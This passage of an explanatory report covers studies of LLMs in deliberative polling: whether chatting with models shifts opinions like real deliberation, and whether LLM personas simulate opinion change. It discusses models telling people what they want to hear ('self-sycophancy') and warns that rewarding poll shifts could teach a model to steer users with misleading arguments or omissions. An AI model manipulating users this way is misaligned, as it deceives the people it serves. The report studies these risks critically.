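For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after the conversations with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively correlated for American politics (p = 0.02) and for chatbots (p = 0.01). The p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least this strong if none existed. The correlation was not significant for the travel conversations (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so it appears to come from discussing the policy rather than from repeating the survey or using a chatbot.

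The correlation is encouraging, but it compares only averages. Suppose equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans rate a proposal, and their average ratings start at 8 and 4. After a deliberative poll, the Democrats are still at 8 and the Republicans have moved to 5. After conversations with a chatbot, the two averages are 8.5 and 4.5. The overall average has risen from 6 to 6.5 in both cases, but the gap between the parties has shrunk from 4 to 3 in the poll and stayed at 4 after the chats.

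Something like this seems to have happened. In the original polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points (p = 0.02). After the LLM conversations, it grew by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from no change (p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves more caution than the main result.

They also measured the standard deviation of everyone's opinions, regardless of party. It fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose after the conversations with LLMs, by 0.11 on American politics and 0.10 on chatbots. The rise was not significantly different from the change in the control group (p = 0.07), so the evidence supports the conclusion that the conversations did not reduce disagreement as the polls had, but not that LLMs polarise people.

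Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more than a political opponent would have. The setting could also explain the result, because people chatted alone with a model for ten minutes, whereas participants in Dallas spent a weekend with members of the other party.

The choice of topics may also have reduced the opportunity for opinions to change. The benchmark leaves out immigration because the facts had changed since 2019, but immigration produced some of the largest opinion shifts in Dallas. More topics will drop out as the polls age, unless someone funds new polls.

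The six models had similar effects, but a developer's choices could still matter on particular topics. Dividing the people who discussed policy among six models and 12 topics leaves only about 43 for each combination, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences between models on a single topic.

### Whether personas change as people do

A council with little money might skip the participants and ask an LLM to answer as thousands of different residents, show these personas the arguments about the car charge, and record how their answers changed. Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested this idea in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, using data from America in One Room. They built a persona for each participant from 13 characteristics, including party, age, race, income and state. The LLM answered the survey questions as each persona, then answered them again with the briefing in its prompt but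 without seeing its earlier answers.

The largest failures were on five statements about "those people", such as "They are not thinking clearly." Wali and Tayyab treat these as a measure of hostility to the other party, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Respondents | Number | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| People in Dallas | 431 to 464 per statement | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | 526 personas | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 526 personas | −1.36 |
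| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 personas | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 personas | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 personas | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, while people became less hostile. The personas of three other models also became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as people did. DeepSeek's barely changed, though the difference between DeepSeek and people was not statistically significant. The Claude, Llama and DeepSeek figures come from smaller samples, so comparisons between models are rough.

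Wali and Tayyab call the underlying fault "self-sycophancy", in which a model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing. They acknowledge that they can't tell from the answers alone what is happening inside the model.

### The irrelevant briefing

To test whether the political content mattered, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles on topics such as the history of pasta, gardening and chess. The average change for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini was then −0.75. GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile only after reading about policy, so reading a long text is not enough to explain the hostility.

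The test also shows that some of each model's apparent opinion change in the main results comes from having more text in the prompt. An article about pasta, which should not affect anyone's opinion of their political opponents, moved the personas' opinions more than three times as far as a weekend of deliberation moved people's.

Subtracting the irrelevant-briefing result would give a better estimate of the policy material's effect. After this subtraction, GPT-5.1's personas moved by +1.25, which makes the reversal look worse, and Gemini's moved by −0.61, less than half the original figure. Wali and Tayyab did not test the irrelevant briefing on the other three models.

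### Weaknesses in the comparison

The human figure of −0.21 is itself misleading. Four of the five statements are negative, but the fifth says that "those people" have good reasons for their views, so a higher rating is friendlier. People's ratings of that statement rose by 1.01. Wali and Tayyab averaged it with the others without reversing it, which cancelled out much of the improvement on the negative statements. Reversing it changes the averages as follows:

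| Respondents | Published average | Average with the positive statement reversed |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.21 | −0.62 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | +0.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | −1.31 |

GPT-5.1 still moves in the wrong direction, so the most important finding still holds. But Gemini now moves about twice as far as people do, instead of six times as far. The claims about Claude and Llama would probably weaken too, because the human figure they are compared with has tripled.

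It is also unclear whom the statements describe. Fishkin and colleagues report that the survey asked about people "who disagree with you strongly", not about the other party. The statements shown to the personas referred only to "those people". The 200 personas of independents had no opposing party to have in mind, yet they showed GPT-5.1's largest increase in hostility, at 0.69.

Wali and Tayyab partly addressed this by naming the parties and leaving out the independents. Hostility to the other party then rose by only 0.24 among GPT-5.1's personas. Among Gemini's it fell by 0.34, much closer to the human result. When the statements named the persona's own party, the average scores changed by −1.09 for GPT-5.1 and +0.42 for Gemini. Wali and Tayyab say Gemini follows a stereotype of favouring one's own party. However, the statements were mostly negative, so a higher score suggests that its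 personas became more critical of their own side, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

The most serious weakness is that the personas only read a briefing, while the people also spent a weekend talking to one another and questioning experts. This difference could matter a great deal. Fishkin and colleagues cite studies in which participants who received only information changed their views little or not at all, and argue that information alone can make partisans more entrenched. The Stanford Woods Institute's *Q&A America in One Room Climate Change* credits moderated dialogue with the opposite effect.

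If that is right, GPT-5.1's increase in hostility might resemble how people would react after reading the briefing alone at home. But Wali and Tayyab cite a study of more than 10,000 people and 52 issues that found almost no such backlash. The fair test would be to give some people only the briefing and compare the personas with them.

Wali and Tayyab made the simulation more like the human experience by showing personas comments from other simulated participants. This improved GPT-5.1's results, lowering its average change from +0.50 to +0.17, but Gemini's overshoot grew to 18 times the published human figure.

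The models also had little chance to reason. Wali and Tayyab switched off GPT-5.1's reasoning and made every model reply with a single number in the main tests. This is a reasonable test of cheap simulated surveys, which often work this way, but a less convincing test of whether LLMs can "reason through new information like humans", the question that opens the paper. When Gemini wrote out its reasoning first, its answers no longer moved in the opposite direction from people's on any of the five statements, but they still moved too far.

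Despite these faults, the study gives a council good reason to check simulated changes of opinion before trusting them. GPT-5.1's personas could have led a council to cancel a public meeting for fear of making residents more hostile. Stronger models have since replaced the five in the study and might do better, but someone would have to test them against people first.

### Influence and imitation

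DeliberationBench measured how real people's views changed after they talked to an LLM, and found that they moved in broadly the same direction as in the deliberative polls. Wali and Tayyab instead had models simulate people whose views might change, and found that no model changed its answers as people had. The two results are compatible because influencing people's views and simulating how those views change are different abilities.

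An LLM could explain the car charge well enough for a sceptical resident to reconsider and still fail to predict how she would answer afterwards. The studies also differ in their outcomes, since DeliberationBench measures views on policies, while the persona study's clearest failures concern attitudes to opponents. On policy questions, the average change among GPT-5.1's personas differed from that among people by only 0.04 points, though an average over 47 proposals can hide errors in opposite directions.

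Success at one of these tasks is not evidence of success at the other. A council could not cite DeliberationBench to justify replacing residents with personas, and the persona study does not show that talking to GPT-5.1 would make residents more hostile.

### Poll shifts as a training target

Hewitt and colleagues warn against using DeliberationBench to reward a chatbot for shifting users' opinions the way the polls shifted participants' opinions. A developer might want to do this if deliberation produces better-informed opinions.

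For example, support among Democrats in Dallas for one of the benchmark's 65 proposals, a savings bond for every child, fell from 62% to 21%. A model could earn a high reward by learning to talk people out of the bond, even with misleading arguments or by hiding the case in its favour. Training on the results of a fair process could therefore produce a model that steers people towards the conclusions participants happened to reach in 2019.

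A model trained on the benchmark would also have only 65 numbers to learn from, one average shift for each proposal, so it could learn the preferred direction on each without getting any better at discussing a new issue. Rewarding the model for reducing disagreement would be no safer, because it might learn to make people agree by leaving out whatever divides them.

A model can also differ from the polls for good reasons. If new evidence showed that savings bonds worked much better than participants had believed, an honest model should tell users about it, which might raise support for the bonds. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences case by case, especially those that would benefit the company that made the model. Differences that benefit the company are a real possibility with the 36 proposals on chatbots, some of which concern the use of personal data or romantic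 relationships with users.

The benchmark is more useful as an occasional check. A developer could test each new model on it, read the conversations behind any unexpected shift, and keep the results out of training. New polls on topics the developer has not seen would make the check much stronger.

Rewarding the quality of a discussion rather than its outcome seems more promising. Goyal and colleagues used an LLM to label 6,232 statements from the 2021 event held with American colleges. Groups that expressed more support for a proposal tended to move towards it, and the link was stronger where participants gave better justifications. Introducing new information had no similar effect.

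Giving reasons does not favour either side, so it makes a better target than a particular shift in opinion. But the study did not show that good justifications caused people to change their minds. Even participants who had not spoken on a topic tended to move in the direction their group favoured, which could reflect persuasion or a wish to fit in. A model trained to produce justifications might also learn to make weak arguments sound well supported.

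The objection to training on poll shifts is weaker for personas, because imitating people's changes of opinion is what a simulation is supposed to do. Wali and Tayyab suggest running a small deliberative poll on the topic first. If the personas move too far, the developer can scale their changes down, and if they move in the wrong direction, the developer should not use them. This is sensible, but a council still has to bring some residents together. Scaling also corrects only the average change, so it can't fix a model in which the wrong personas change their minds.

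### Whether the discussions are available for training

The survey answers from America in One Room are public. The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room Results* says that the data are for research only and that recordings of the discussions remain confidential. A developer can therefore study how much people's ratings changed but can't train a facilitator on what they said.

Of the online events that Goyal and colleagues analysed, only the 2021 college event has discussions linked to survey answers. Its 6,232 labelled statements are far fewer than the eight million utterances in ParlaMint, but they might be more useful for some purposes, such as testing whether a model can identify which groups changed their views. The discussions and answers are linked only by group, so researchers can't tell which remark persuaded which person.

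These events would also be a poor source of training data for a mediator. A deliberative poll doesn't aim for agreement, so participants don't write or rate group statements. The closest material comes from the end of each online discussion, when participants draft, edit and rank questions for the experts. Those rankings might help a model learn which questions a group wants answered, but not which decision its members could accept.

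Future organisers could fill some of these gaps by asking participants for permission to use their words in training, securely linking each person's remarks to their survey answers, and having everyone rate several draft statements. They would have to ask for permission before the event, and the request might make people more guarded, as the prospect of publication seemed to do on the US interest-rate committee.
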